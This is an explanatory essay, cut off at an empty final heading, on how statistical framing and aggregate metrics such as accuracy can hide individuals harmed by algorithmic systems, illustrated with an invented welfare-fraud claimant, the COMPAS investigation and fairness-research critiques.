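# People as data points: how statistical framing can hide the individuals harmed by algorithms

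## Critical data studies and how a person becomes a data point

Critical data studies is an academic field that examines how people and institutions make data, who controls the data, and what happens to the people the data describe. It draws on geography, media studies, sociology, anthropology and philosophy, among other disciplines, and most of its work is qualitative. Scholars in the field often argue that operators who judge a system by rates and averages overlook the individuals it injures. Understanding how a person gets into a dataset helps in testing that claim.

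### Where the field came from

States have long kept records on people. Kitchin and Lauriault's *Toward Critical Data Studies* mentions ancient Egyptian tax records of land and livestock, and the Domesday Book of 1086. Datafication is a newer development, in which companies and governments turn more and more of daily life into data they can store, compare and act on. This data is often a by-product of phones, card payments and websites.

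Around 2011, the result was usually called "big data", and much of the talk about it was excited. Two social scientists, danah boyd and Kate Crawford, raised doubts in a symposium paper, *Six Provocations for Big Data* (2011), and then in a journal article, *Critical Questions for Big Data* (2012). They thought that "a capacity to search, aggregate, and cross-reference large data sets" mattered more than size, as did the widespread belief that such datasets give a higher and more objective kind of knowledge. They challenged that belief by pointing out that analysts who "clean" data choose which attributes to count and which to ignore, and that data lose meaning when cut down to fit a model. For example, phone records may show that a worker spends more time with colleagues than with a spouse, but that doesn't mean the colleagues matter more.

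The field got its name in May 2014, when the geographers Craig Dalton and Jim Thatcher published *What does a critical data studies look like and why do we care*, a list of seven provocations, in *Society and Space*. One of the seven is that data are never raw, because somebody has always decided what to quantify, store and throw away. In their example, one person clicks "like" on Facebook in agreement, another sardonically and a third out of pity, but the dataset holds three identical likes. They did not want critics to give up on data, and also asked how people could use data of their own against the institutions that usually hold it.

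That July, Kitchin and Lauriault (2014) set out a programme for the field in *Towards Critical Data Studies*, the working-paper version of their chapter. Its central term is the "data assemblage", which means a dataset together with everything that shapes it, including laws, budgets, theories, machines, staff and markets. Their main example is a census. Many parties negotiate its questions, politicians argue over its cost, and the people it counts sometimes fight back, as when Germans boycotted the census in the 1980s or New Zealanders campaigned for "New Zealander" to count as an ethnicity.

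*Critical Data Studies* (Kitchin, 2025), an A-to-Z guide to a field that had by then produced thousands of papers, has 413 entries on the field's vocabulary. Kitchin acknowledges that many of these concepts are in their infancy and do not yet rest on strong empirical work, which seems right. Interviews and institutional histories are good at showing how a dataset came about but much less good at showing how many people it harmed.

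### One claimant, step by step

In an invented case, Joan Pickering is 52, cleans offices, rents a flat, and claims a means-tested housing benefit (one that shrinks as income rises). The agency that pays her uses software to pick out claims for its fraud investigators. The figures are made up, but the steps are ordinary.

Joan fills in a form with boxes for her date of birth, address, rent, monthly earnings and the number of adults in her household. Other people had already decided which boxes to include. *Configuring Data Subjects*, by Dalmer, Newman-Griffis and colleagues, uses the term "data funnel" for the series of decisions that narrows the unlimited number of things one could note about a person to the few that end up in a record. Its example is an application for disability benefit. Officials first have to settle what disability is. A medical definition calls for diagnoses, while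 a social one calls for facts about the applicant's surroundings, so the two definitions lead to different forms. The applicant can choose what to stress, but can do very little to answer a question that isn't on the form. The chapter also gives a decent reason for working this way. Fixed criteria and fixed sources of information help an agency treat applicants equally and account for its decisions afterwards.

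**Fitting into categories.** Joan's employer pays her £620 every four weeks. The form asks for monthly earnings, so she spreads thirteen payments over twelve months and writes £672. In October she is paid on the 3rd and the 31st, so her employer reports £1,240 for that month. Her son sleeps on her sofa three nights a week when he works nearby. He has a home elsewhere, so under the rules she is right to put down one adult. But his bank still writes to him at her address, and a commercial credit file that the agency buys lists two adults there. Joan's record now shows an earnings mismatch and an undeclared adult, although she answered both questions correctly.

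Joan had mentioned her son on the phone, and a caseworker typed a note about him. The analysts who build the software leave out such notes because free text is hard to turn into columns. They also merge rare types of household and discard columns with too many gaps. These are all forms of abstraction, which means keeping some details of a thing and leaving out others for a stated purpose. An agency that handles 20,000 claims a month cannot do without abstraction, but in Joan's case it removed the one sentence that would have cleared her.

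**Labelling and scoring.** To build the model, the analysts take several thousand old claims that auditors once checked in full. They label each claim 1 if the auditor found an overpayment and 0 if not. (The label does not separate fraud from an honest slip, though the investigators who receive the results work in a fraud department.) They then fit a logistic regression, a standard statistical technique that gives each feature of a record a weight, adds up the weights, and converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. Suppose every claim starts at −5, an earnings mismatch adds 1.6, a second adult at the address adds 1.2, and two or more changes of personal details in a year add 0.7. Joan changed her bank and her phone number in the spring, so she gets all three:

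$$z = -5 + 1.6 + 1.2 + 0.7 = -1.5, \qquad \text{score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{1.5}} \approx 0.18$$

A claimant with none of the three features scores about 0.007. If the model fits well, Joan's 0.18 means auditors found an overpayment in about 18 of every 100 past claims that looked like hers. Kitchin classes such scores as "data derivatives", a term Louise Amoore coined for the risk scores border officials use when they act on an inference about what a traveller might do.

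The software has produced an estimate, and someone must now decide how to act on it. The agency has enough investigators for 1,000 cases a month, so a manager sorts the 20,000 claims by score and sets the cutoff at 0.15, which leaves 1,000 above it. Joan's score is above the cutoff, so the agency suspends her payments and gives her fourteen days to send documents. With half as many investigators, the manager would have set the cutoff higher, and Joan might well have kept her money, though nothing about her would be different.

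**Entering the error rate.** An investigator reads Joan's payslips, sees the two October paydays, and restores the benefit. That makes Joan a false positive, a person whom the system wrongly flagged. A false negative is a person whom the system wrongly missed, here someone whom the agency overpaid and did not flag. "Positive" carries no praise; it means only that the software raised a flag. At the end of the month the agency's results look like this:

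| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overpaid | 200 (true positives) | 200 (false negatives) | 400 |
| Correctly paid | 800 (false positives) | 18,800 (true negatives) | 19,600 |

This table gives several correct error figures, which differ because they divide by different groups of people. Accuracy, the share of all claims that the system sorted correctly, is 19,000 out of 20,000, or 95%. The false positive rate, the share of correctly paid people who were wrongly flagged, is 800 out of 19,600, or about 4%. The false negative rate, the share of overpaid people whom the system missed, is 50%. Of the 1,000 people flagged, 800 had been correctly paid. Accuracy is an aggregate metric, one number that summarises a system's results over many people, and Joan's claim is one of the 20,000 it covers.

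The purpose of a flag determines which kind of error harms people. In a fraud system, the false positives lose their income while they wait. If the same agency used a similar model to find tenants who need urgent help, the false negatives would go without it. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, so lowering it in the fraud system catches more overpayments and also suspends more people like Joan.

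A real agency's table would also be less tidy, because somebody has to find out the truth about each claim before it can go in a cell. The agency would know about the 200 missed overpayments only if auditors checked claims that the software did not flag, and many agencies would rather spend those hours on flagged ones. Joan could have ended up in the wrong cell too. If she had been on night shifts and missed the fourteen-day deadline, the agency might have closed her claim as "no evidence supplied", and an analyst could easily have counted that as a successful flag.

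The Dutch government used a system of this general kind, *Systeem Risico Indicatie* (SyRI), to detect welfare fraud. In 2020 a Dutch court ruled the legislation behind it unlawful. In *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment*, van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) describe this as one of the first rulings in which a court struck down such a system for breaching the right to privacy. They also think its immediate effects are limited, because the court confined itself to the circumstances of the case and said little about automated fraud detection in general. The court based its ruling on privacy, not on the number of people wrongly flagged.

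### Two older ideas

Joan's score compares her with other people, and the habit of understanding a person through a population goes back at least to the Belgian astronomer Adolphe Quetelet. Astronomers of his day measured a star's position many times, took the average as the best estimate, and treated the scatter around it as error. In a treatise of 1835, Quetelet applied this method to people. He averaged heights, weights and crime rates, and described an "average man" from whom actual people deviate much as single observations deviate from a star's true position. Some of his evidence was impressive, since crime and marriage rates stayed steady from year to year although nobody could say who would offend or marry next. The economist Antoine Augustin Cournot objected in 1843 that a man put together from averages might be impossible, just as averaging the sides of right-angled triangles generally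 does not produce a right-angled triangle. For example, averaging triangles with sides 3, 4, 5 and 5, 12, 13 gives sides of 4, 8 and 9, and 16 + 64 is 80, where a right angle needs 81. Averages also become standards that people are expected to meet. Kitchin and Lauriault, following the philosopher Ian Hacking, list this among the things that data systems do, and one of their examples is diets that aim at an expected body mass index, a ratio Quetelet devised.

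The second idea is the "data double", from Haggerty and Ericson (2000), in *The surveillant assemblage*. The two sociologists thought that Orwell's Big Brother and Foucault's panopticon (a prison in which one guard could be watching any inmate) no longer described surveillance very well, because many separate systems of observation were merging with no single watcher at the centre. These systems break a person down into streams of data and recombine the streams elsewhere as a profile, and institutions then act on the profile in place of the person. Joan's double is a woman who has an undeclared lodger and whose October looks suspicious. Haggerty and Ericson called the double bodiless, a thing "of pure virtuality". Abbey and Akbari (2025), in *A Critique of Surveillant Assemblage*, disagree, because people still live with what institutions do to their doubles, some groups far more than others.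 Some people also change their behaviour to suit, like the asylum seekers who adopt a certain accent for their interviews. The objection seems sound, since Joan herself is the one who cannot pay the rent.

### Four activities that people run together

Complaints about "reducing people to data" can refer to any of four activities, and a remedy for one may not help with the others.

Collecting data on people means gathering and linking their records, as Joan's agency does when it buys a credit file. This can wrong someone even if every record is accurate and no decision follows; the SyRI ruling, for example, was about privacy. Classifying people means putting them into categories such as "one adult" or "two adults". These categories may have no place for a son who sleeps on the sofa, and a larger sample would not fix this. Hacking adds that people sometimes come to see themselves through the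 category they are put in and so change what it describes, which he calls the looping effect.

Prediction uses other people's records to estimate something unknown about one person, as the 0.18 does for Joan. Even with full consent, accurate records and sensible categories, most people who score 0.18 will turn out to have been correctly paid. Aggregate reporting summarises what happened to many people in a figure such as 95% accuracy. It does nothing to Joan directly, because by then the agency has already stopped her money and given it back. Its effects depend on whether the people who read the figure decide to keep, change or scrap the system.

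Dalmer and colleagues make a related distinction between data used to learn about a population and data that stand for an individual within it. The two are easy to confuse because the same rows can serve both purposes. A national statistician can use Joan's row to estimate average rents without harming her. The questions from here on are mainly about prediction and aggregate reporting, and include collection and classification where they affect those two.

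## The argument that aggregation hides the people harmed

Scholars in critical data studies and AI ethics argue that people who judge a system by its averages lose sight of those it harms. The argument appears most directly in two texts, which concern different kinds of numbers.

Raji (2020), in *The Discomfort of Death Counts*, wrote about the dashboards that tracked COVID-19 deaths in the United States, where the toll had passed 100,000. Raji, then at the AI Now Institute in New York, was addressing fellow data scientists. When they aggregate, she wrote, "we obfuscate the humanity of those our systems represent and impact", partly out of fear of the human being in the record. Her examples come from politics and television. President Trump set a toll approaching 100,000 beside a projection of 2.2 million, which was an estimate for a country that took no measures at all. Rudy Giuliani, a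 former mayor of New York, brought up 647,000 deaths a year from heart disease while arguing against money for contact tracing. The television host Dr. Phil wanted the economy to reopen and mentioned 360,000 deaths a year in swimming pools. (The true figure is about 3,500.)

Raji thinks that people who object to these comparisons because car accidents aren't contagious, and who want more honest comparisons instead, have "already missed the point", because each death would still be a number to compare with other numbers. She wanted the dashboards to show names and faces, and suspected that these would make the count harder to dismiss.

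Arguments against relying on numbers usually need some numbers, and this one does too. Raji corrects the swimming-pool figure because a hundredfold error misleads viewers about risk, whatever they feel about the dead. Her remark that many of the dead were old, poor or Black also depends on someone having counted. She does show that even a correct count can lead to comparisons that make deaths feel acceptable.

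Two years later, Birhane, Ruane and colleagues (2022), in *The Forgotten Margins of AI Ethics*, cited Raji and applied the idea to research on algorithmic fairness. Researchers often define fairness as a mathematical condition, such as equal error rates for two groups, and adjust a model until it meets the condition. Birhane and colleagues argue that this turns the failures of AI systems into a distant statistical problem and lets people overlook the "impacted individuals behind each data point". They add that treating fairness as a number in a table may be convenient for privileged people, whom the systems seldom injure. This charge is more surprising than Raji's because politicians who quote death tolls may want to play down the deaths, whereas fairness researchers are trying to protect the people they are said to overlook.

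### The steps of the argument

Neither text sets the argument out formally. Reconstructed, it runs like this:

1. A record leaves out most of what is true of the person it stands for.
2. Institutions judge a system by aggregate metrics computed from such records.
3. The people who decide whether to keep or change the system see only those metrics.
4. Decision-makers do not weigh what they do not see.
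5. So decision-makers overlook the harm that the system does to individuals.

Records undeniably drop detail, and institutions at least commonly rely on aggregates. The claim that decision-makers see only the metrics is more doubtful. At Joan's agency, an investigator read her payslips. He saw individuals all day but had no say over the cutoff, while the manager who set it saw a table. The premise works better as a claim about how organisations divide their labour, with the staff who see individual cases having no part in making the rule. One could check this in any given agency by asking who receives which reports.

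What the manager overlooks depends on which figures his report includes. If it includes the 800 false positives, he knows that 800 people wrongly lost their payments for a while, but not that Joan was one of them or how missing her rent affected her. If it gives only accuracy, he doesn't know about the 800 either, though both figures can be calculated from the same table.

The argument assumes that people who don't see the individuals harmed will not give weight to the harm. This is a psychological claim, and it is not always true. Road engineers, for example, lower speed limits because of casualty statistics about people they will never meet. It may still be true as a tendency, and Raji, who writes "perhaps", claims no more than that.

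Even if all its premises are true, the argument does not show that using fewer aggregates would make the people harmed more visible. An agency that kept no error table would still have wrongly suspended 800 people, and it would not know how many there were.

### Four different complaints

People who make this argument move between four complaints, often within a paragraph. They need separate evidence.

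| Complaint | What it says about Joan | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Information is lost | The agency's figures do not reveal that its errors fall on people paid every four weeks | The arithmetic of error rates; registers of harms to individuals |
| Concern is blunted | The manager knows about the 800 but cares less because they reach him as a number | Experiments that compare reactions to one identified person and to a statistic |
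| The affected are not heard | Joan could not shape the form or correct her record before the agency stopped her money | Studies of public involvement in design, and of reviews and appeals |
| The treatment is wrong in itself | It wrongs Joan to judge her by other people's records, even when the result is right | Philosophical argument; no experiment could settle it |

Raji mostly objects that aggregation makes officials care less about the people harmed, though her statement that data are "humans to be seen" suggests she would object even if officials cared deeply. Birhane and colleagues focus more on the information that aggregation loses, especially about history and power, and on who gets heard.

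Each complaint needs a different remedy. Breaking an error rate down by pay cycle would restore information, but it wouldn't make a callous manager care. Photographs of claimants might move him without showing him which rule to change. An appeal could have restored Joan's money even if nobody felt anything about her. It's also easy to defend the argument unfairly by switching from one complaint to another. Someone who is told that statistics are how we discover most harms can reply that statistics are cold. That may be true, but the person making that reply has conceded the point about information.

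### Do researchers overlook the people harmed?

If designers and researchers lose sight of the people affected, their writing should show signs of it. Birhane and colleagues looked for such signs in papers from the two main conferences on AI ethics, the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) and the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES). They gathered the 535 papers published there from 2018 to 2021 and analysed the abstract, introduction, and conclusion or discussion of 526 of them.

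The annotators called a paper "concrete" if it tied ethical questions to an existing technology, a specific group or living people. They called it "abstract" if it relied on universal principles, thought experiments or mathematical formulations without such a context. They also graded how far each paper dealt with disparate impact, which is harm that falls more heavily on some people than on others. The grades were strong, medium, weak, "inadequate" (for naive or harmful treatments) and "agnostic" (for papers that mention no impact on any individual or group). Two people independently annotated 91% of the papers. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce), was between 0.91 and 0.93, which is very high for judgements of this kind.

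They classed 52% of the papers as concrete. On engagement, they rated 40% as agnostic (50% at AIES and 25% at FAccT) and 31% as weak. Most of the weak papers mentioned harm without naming who suffers it. But between 2018 and 2021, the concrete share rose from 41% to 59%, the agnostic share fell from 61% to 29%, and the share with medium or strong engagement rose from 12% to 37%.

Forty per cent is a lot at conferences that exist to discuss such harms. But the high agreement shows only that the annotators applied their labels consistently, and the labels are crude. A philosophy paper on whether robots could have rights might well count as agnostic without having overlooked anybody. The survey also rates papers more highly for naming groups, most often by race or gender, so a paper can get the highest rating without mentioning any individual. The share halved in three years even though researchers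 were still using statistics in 2021, which counts against the view that abstract methods must hide people.

The sample is also old. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) counts 1,775 papers from the two conferences up to mid-2025, so the 526 are at most the earliest third. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is a newer but much narrower review, covering 43 papers on trustworthiness from the same conferences. It found that the research still tended to stress technical precision at the expense of social and ethical considerations. The reviewers' agreement score on a trial batch was 0.62, which suggests that this sort of coding is hard.

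The largest count comes from *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026), which used a language model to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. Of the AI safety papers, 94% relied on automated metrics and 11% mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of the AI ethics papers. Eight of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race. Part of the gap between 11% and 78% comes from the classification itself, because Silva told the model to put a paper under ethics if its main topic was harm that AI systems do to people and groups. Safety papers covered matters such as misuse and loss of control. The count would also miss any paper that discusses harm only in its body. The 94% figure is more informative because it supports the premise that researchers judge systems by aggregates.

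The findings above concern what researchers write, but two smaller studies asked people about their work. In *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (2025), the participants who worked on AI itself judged systems solely by standard metrics such as precision (the share of a system's positive results that are correct). Participants from human-computer interaction brought up bias and its effects more often. Twelve participants, a majority, thought their work would not influence how later researchers or users see human communication.

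Mothilal, Lalani and colleagues (2025), in *Talking About the Assumption in the Room*, interviewed 22 machine-learning practitioners about the assumptions they make, including which facts to treat as inessential. They found that practitioners tend to deal with assumptions reactively and record them vaguely. A manager who wants to know what the software ignores has to rely on these records. In Joan's agency, no document would show that the caseworkers' notes were left out.

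Researchers rely on aggregates, and many publish little about the people affected. The argument is that harm goes unnoticed when officials and designers make decisions, but none of these studies followed an official or a designer through an actual decision.

### COMPAS, with and without the defendants

One dataset lets readers compare two ways of writing about the same people. In May 2016 the American news organisation ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, an investigation of COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. The reporters obtained the scores of over 7,000 people whom police in one Florida county, Broward, had arrested during 2013 or 2014, and compared each score with any new charges that the person faced within two years.

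The central finding of ProPublica's "Machine Bias" is that the COMPAS risk assessment tool made different errors for Black and white defendants. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the tool had labelled 44.9% of Black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants as higher risk. Among those who did reoffend, it had labelled 28.0% of Black defendants and 47.7% of white defendants as lower risk. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, disputed the analysis.

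"Machine Bias" opens with two people. Brisha Borden, who is Black and was 18, picked up a child's bicycle while a friend took a scooter, together worth $80. Vernon Prater, who is white and was 41, shoplifted $86.35 worth of tools. He had served five years for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery, while she had a juvenile record of misdemeanours. COMPAS rated her risk of reoffending 8 out of 10 and his 3. Two years later she had no new charges, and he was serving eight years for a warehouse burglary.

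Both Borden's story and the statistics are necessary to the argument of ProPublica's "Machine Bias". The story shows readers what a false positive means in someone's life. But any imperfect tool produces cases this bad, and a defender of COMPAS could have searched the same data for a Black defendant who reoffended after a low score and a white defendant who did not reoffend after a high one. Only the error rates show that false positives were about twice as common for Black defendants. Researchers at Florida State University had earlier missed this disparity, calling the tool's accuracy "equivalent" across races without checking whether its mistakes went in different directions. In this case, comparing the right rates revealed the harm.

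The named cases also differ in how clearly they show that a score caused harm. Borden spent two nights in jail after a judge raised her bond from a recommended $0 to $1,000. The judge said he did not remember the case or whether her score had influenced him. Paul Zilly's case in Wisconsin is much clearer. He had stolen a lawnmower and some tools, and the prosecution and defence had agreed on a year in county jail. After looking at the COMPAS scores, the judge rejected the deal and gave him two years in state prison. On appeal, the judge cut the sentence to 18 months and said he would probably have given that originally without COMPAS. He thus put the harm on record as six extra months in Zilly's sentence, which no error rate would have revealed.

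Borden declined repeated requests to comment, so the article that made her the best-known false positive in the field does not include her own account. It quotes her friend Sade Jones, who describes being turned down for work at a McDonald's and a dollar store because of her record. Putting faces on dashboards, as Raji wishes, would make the people harmed more visible, but it would not by itself ensure that they are heard.

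ProPublica's data became a standard test set for fairness research. Birhane and colleagues read the conference papers that cite it and list fourteen as examples. They report that many of the papers mention the investigation only in passing and then try to make the prediction of reoffending fairer, and that few examine where the data came from, what counts as reoffending when police arrest some groups more readily than others, or whether a better prediction tool would leave marginalised people better off. Birhane and colleagues' main example is a 2021 paper by Taskesen and colleagues, which introduces a statistical test for fairness and applies it to the COMPAS data. They praise its aim but criticise its lack of context. They also find exceptions, including a study of racial bias in the arrest records.

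This criticism seems a little harsh on Taskesen and colleagues. Statisticians need real data to show that a test works, and they can't be expected to include a history of American policing in every such paper. The criticism is stronger against the literature as a whole. If dozens of papers adjust the same 7,000 records and hardly any discuss whether Broward County should score people on arrest, then the field has settled that question by default. Birhane and colleagues do not say how many of the papers fail in this way, so the size of the problem is unclear.

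### Five ways to abstract badly

Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) argue in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* that most fairness research draws a boundary around the model, its inputs and its outputs, and leaves out the courtroom or workplace where the model is used. They consider this a category error because fairness is a property of institutions such as courts and employers, not of the tools they use. They describe five "abstraction traps" that lead careful people to ignore what matters, using the running example of a tool that advises judges on whether to release a defendant before trial.

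The framing trap is to model only part of the system that has to be fair. A pretrial tool predicts whether a defendant will miss a court date, but a judge decides whether to release the defendant, set bail or order detention. Suppose a tool wrongly recommends detention for 10 of every 100 harmless defendants in each of two groups, so its designers certify it as fair. If the judge overrules half of those recommendations for one group and none for the other, the court detains 5 harmless people per 100 in one group and 10 in the other, even though the tool's recommendations were equally accurate for harmless defendants in both groups.

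Designers fall into the portability trap when they move a tool to a setting that doesn't fit its assumptions. Programmers learn to value reusable code, so they may use the same classifier for hiring, lending and bail. Selbst and colleagues compare this to the anthropologist Madeleine Akrich's study of French light bulbs and generators that failed in West Africa. The engineers had not considered how villagers would share a generator or pay for the electricity. Two court districts may also differ enough that a tool built for one fails in the other.

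The formalism trap is to treat a mathematical definition as the whole meaning of fairness. The law often depends on reasons and procedure. Firing someone because of their race is illegal, but firing the same person for another reason may be legal, even though the outcome is the same. When mathematical definitions of fairness conflict, people also have to decide which matters more in a setting such as a bail hearing, because mathematics can't settle the question. ProPublica judged COMPAS by whether its error rates were equal for Black and white defendants, while Northpointe replied that its scores were equally accurate for both groups.

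The ripple effect trap is forgetting that a tool changes the setting where people use it. Judges may defer to a score because it looks rigorous, or resist it as an intrusion. If a court measures dangerousness, its judges may gradually care less about rehabilitation, which nobody has measured. Defendants also respond to the tool, and some will presumably lie when answering the COMPAS question about how many of their friends take drugs illegally.

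The solutionism trap is to assume that the answer must be technical. A state that wants fewer people in jail before trial might presume release for everyone charged with a non-violent offence. People won't find this option by using fairness metrics, which only evaluate models.

Only some of the traps bear directly on people like Joan. The framing trap is the most relevant, because the agency's error table records the flag but not the missed rent. A designer could fall into the portability or solutionism trap even while knowing every affected person by name. The paper is a conceptual analysis, so it shows how designers can go wrong but not how often they do.

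Andrus, Dean and colleagues (2021), in *AI Development for the Public Interest*, applied the same list of traps to three areas of AI research. They think each area was built around one danger: extinction for AI safety, inequality for fair machine learning, and accidents for the study of robots and vehicles that work among people. They argue that each avoids some traps only by putting off other risks. If they are right, researchers whose abstractions suit the danger they have in mind may leave out what matters most to someone else.

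### The patients a class deleted

In *Abstracted Away* (2026), Raman, Gallegos and Srivathsa, three graduate students in computing at Cornell and Stanford, make the argument from their own experience. They recall an introductory data science course that required them to build a model of insurance risk from medical records. One step required them to delete the patients whose values lay too far from the norm, because keeping those patients would make the model worse. They noticed that they belonged to the groups they were deleting. A discussion question asked who these patients were and what might follow from dropping them, but the next step used the cleaned data regardless, and the automatic grader did not allow any alternative. The final project ranked students on a leaderboard by standard performance metrics.

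Raman and colleagues sort what they experienced, there and later in graduate school, into four kinds of abstraction. *Testimony abstraction* strips people of their standing to contribute knowledge, as when colleagues treat a critic as naive or not technical enough. *Purpose abstraction* lets the method drift from the goal, as when students in a course meant to teach ethical practice are told about an ethical problem and then graded for ignoring it. *Position abstraction* removes power and circumstance from the data, so that a patient whom the insurer could ruin looks like any other row. *Affect abstraction* is the emotional distance researchers put between themselves and the harm so they can keep working.

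The last of these is close to Raji's suggestion that data scientists are afraid of the person in the record, but it also describes how avoidance becomes a habit. Students under time pressure put their unease aside until later, and by then they are used to ignoring it. Raman and colleagues instead recommend what they call affective attunement, which means noticing discomfort and treating it as a possible sign of real harm, preferably in a group so that the burden does not fall on one junior person.

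This evidence has obvious limits. It consists of 16 hours of the three students' own discussions, recorded over six months, which they coded for themes. They say they are not offering a general theory. They also left out details that might identify anyone, and acknowledge that this makes their account harder to assess. The account lacks the instructors' side and any count of whom the exercise deleted. The students assert, but do not show, that such cleaning falls hardest on disabled people, queer people and ethnic minorities, though this is plausible for disabled people in medical data. Three observant insiders can show that this kind of teaching exists and how it feels to the students it harms. A survey of data science courses could measure how common it is, and would be fairly cheap.

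### Whether only ungrounded abstraction is at fault

Every model leaves things out, and so does every other description of a person. Even ProPublica's summary card for Borden lists only four juvenile misdemeanours, a score of 8 and no later offences. Among the critics, Selbst and colleagues call abstractions "essential to computer science", and Birhane and colleagues allow that abstraction can be vital, at least in fields such as mathematics and art. Leaving out detail cannot in itself be the fault, because all counting requires it, including counting victims.

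Raman and colleagues answer that only *ungrounded* abstraction is at fault. They call abstraction grounded when people deliberately choose what to keep and drop, given the context. It is ungrounded when it removes details critical to the thing being modeled, and so either fails at its stated goal or creates material risks and disproportionate disadvantage.

A hypothetical insurer has 1,000 patients, of whom 990 cost $2,000 a year and 10 cost $80,000. The average is $2,780. If an analyst deletes the 10 as anomalies, the average drops to $2,000, and an insurer that budgets from it will fall 28% short of its costs. The deletion is unjustified even if the insurer cares only about covering its costs. Deleting a patient whose recorded age is 412 would be justified, because the age must be an error.

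Joan's case is much harder. The agency could still meet its goal without the caseworkers' notes. One in five of the claims it flagged was overpaid, against one in fifty overall, so flagging finds overpayments at ten times the rate of random checks. The risk to the 800 was material. Whether the disadvantage was disproportionate depends on which groups the agency compares. It might find no difference between men and women and a large one between people paid monthly and people paid every four weeks. But an analyst would think to compare pay cycles only after hearing a story like Joan's, and the abstraction removed that sort of detail.

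The definition also tends to identify problems late, because officials usually learn that a system has harmed people unfairly only afterwards. If "ungrounded" comes to mean "turned out to harm people unfairly", then the claim that only ungrounded abstraction harms people unfairly is true by definition and doesn't help anyone designing a form. Someone also has to state the goal, since dropping the notes suits an agency that wants its money back but not one that also wants to avoid stopping the rent of people who did nothing wrong.

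Selbst and colleagues give designers a set of questions that takes the five traps in reverse order. Is a technical tool appropriate here at all? Will it change the setting in ways that alter the problem? Can it handle what people there mean by fairness, including their right to contest it? Does it fit this place? Does the analysis include the people who act on the output? Designers can partly answer the questions about setting and fit before launch by running a pilot study and checking where the data came from. Whether to build the tool at all remains a political judgement, and Selbst and colleagues ask only that researchers publish their answers as limitations of the work.

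The agency could test whether leaving out the caseworkers' notes mattered. Before suspending anyone, it could have investigators read the notes on 100 flagged claims and count how many claims the notes clear. If the notes clear only one, leaving them out was probably fine, but if they clear forty, they were critical to not punishing the innocent, and anyone can check that leaving them out was ungrounded. The test only works for details that someone wrote down and kept, so it would have missed Joan's son if she had never mentioned him on the phone. The interviews by Mothilal and colleagues suggest that practitioners often leave a poor record of what they assumed away.

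## How averages conceal errors about individuals

Even designers who write down every assumption usually build a model by minimising one average and then judge it by several others. Cen and Raghavan (2022), in *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule*, point out that common training objectives and scores such as accuracy are averages. Part of their case for a right to be an exception is that a good average guarantees nothing for a particular person. Some of the errors that averages conceal can be found with one more simple calculation, but others would not show up in any single organisation's records.

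### What training minimises

To train a model, analysts choose a penalty, called a loss, for each wrong or partly wrong prediction. A computer then searches for the model with the lowest average loss over the people in the training data:

$$L(h) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(h(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

Here $n$ is the number of people, $x_i$ is the record of person $i$, $y_i$ is what was true of that person, $h$ is the model and $\ell$ is the penalty. In the simplest version, the penalty is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, so the average loss is the error rate.

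Average loss gives every person the same weight. If one model wrongly flags Joan and clears her equally honest neighbour, and a second model does the reverse, the two have the same average loss. The average is also the same whether a hundred errors fall on people scattered across the country or all on cleaners paid every four weeks. Equal weighting has a benefit, since a claimant with friends at the agency counts for no more than Joan does. But it also means that training does not penalise a model more for concentrating its errors on one group than for spreading them out.

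Many tiny gains can also outweigh one large loss. Logistic regression, the technique behind Joan's score, uses a graded penalty, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the truth. Suppose another correctly paid claimant has a score of 0.10. The model gave the truth a probability of 0.90, so the penalty is 0.105. A revised model raises the score to 0.40, which is above the agency's cutoff of 0.15, so the payments stop. The penalty rises to 0.511, an increase of about 0.41. If the revision also lowers the scores of a hundred other correctly paid claimants from 0.010 to 0.005, their penalties fall by about 0.005 each, or 0.5 in all. The average loss falls, so the search selects the revised model, although those hundred claimants were already far below the cutoff.

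Designers can weight errors differently, for instance by counting a wrongly stopped payment as five times as bad as a missed overpayment, but someone must choose that ratio. The new average would still count a wrongly stopped payment the same whether the claimant borrowed the rent from a sister or was evicted.

### A screening programme that is 97.9% accurate

A hypothetical tax authority screens 100,000 people, of whom 1,000 have evaded tax. Its software catches 90% of the evaders and wrongly flags 2% of everyone else.

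| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaded tax | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Paid correctly | 1,980 | 97,020 | 99,000 |
| Total | 2,880 | 97,120 | 100,000 |

Suppose tax software screens 100,000 people, 1,000 of whom have evaded tax, and flags 90% of the evaders and 2% of the honest taxpayers. It is right about 97,920 people, so its accuracy is 97.9%. Yet it wrongly flags 1,980 people, who make up 69% of everyone it flags, because honest taxpayers outnumber evaders by 99 to 1. If 10,000 of the 100,000 had evaded tax, the same two rates would produce 9,000 correct flags and 1,800 wrong ones, and only 17% of those flagged would be honest. A vendor who quotes the two rates without saying how common evasion is hasn't given buyers enough information to work out how likely a flagged person is to have evaded tax.

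Accuracy is also a poor guide here because a program that flagged nobody would be right about 99,000 people, or 99%, and would rank above the software that catches 900 evaders.

Even the full table covers only one year, so it can't show whether the software wrongly flags the same people repeatedly. Suppose the authority screens the same people annually for five years and the table is identical each year. If each year's errors fell at random, the software would wrongly flag about 9,500 honest taxpayers at least once, and almost certainly none of them five times. If the errors came from something lasting in the records, like the bank letters that go to Joan's address for her son, the same 1,980 people would face an investigation every year.

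### One model for groups that differ

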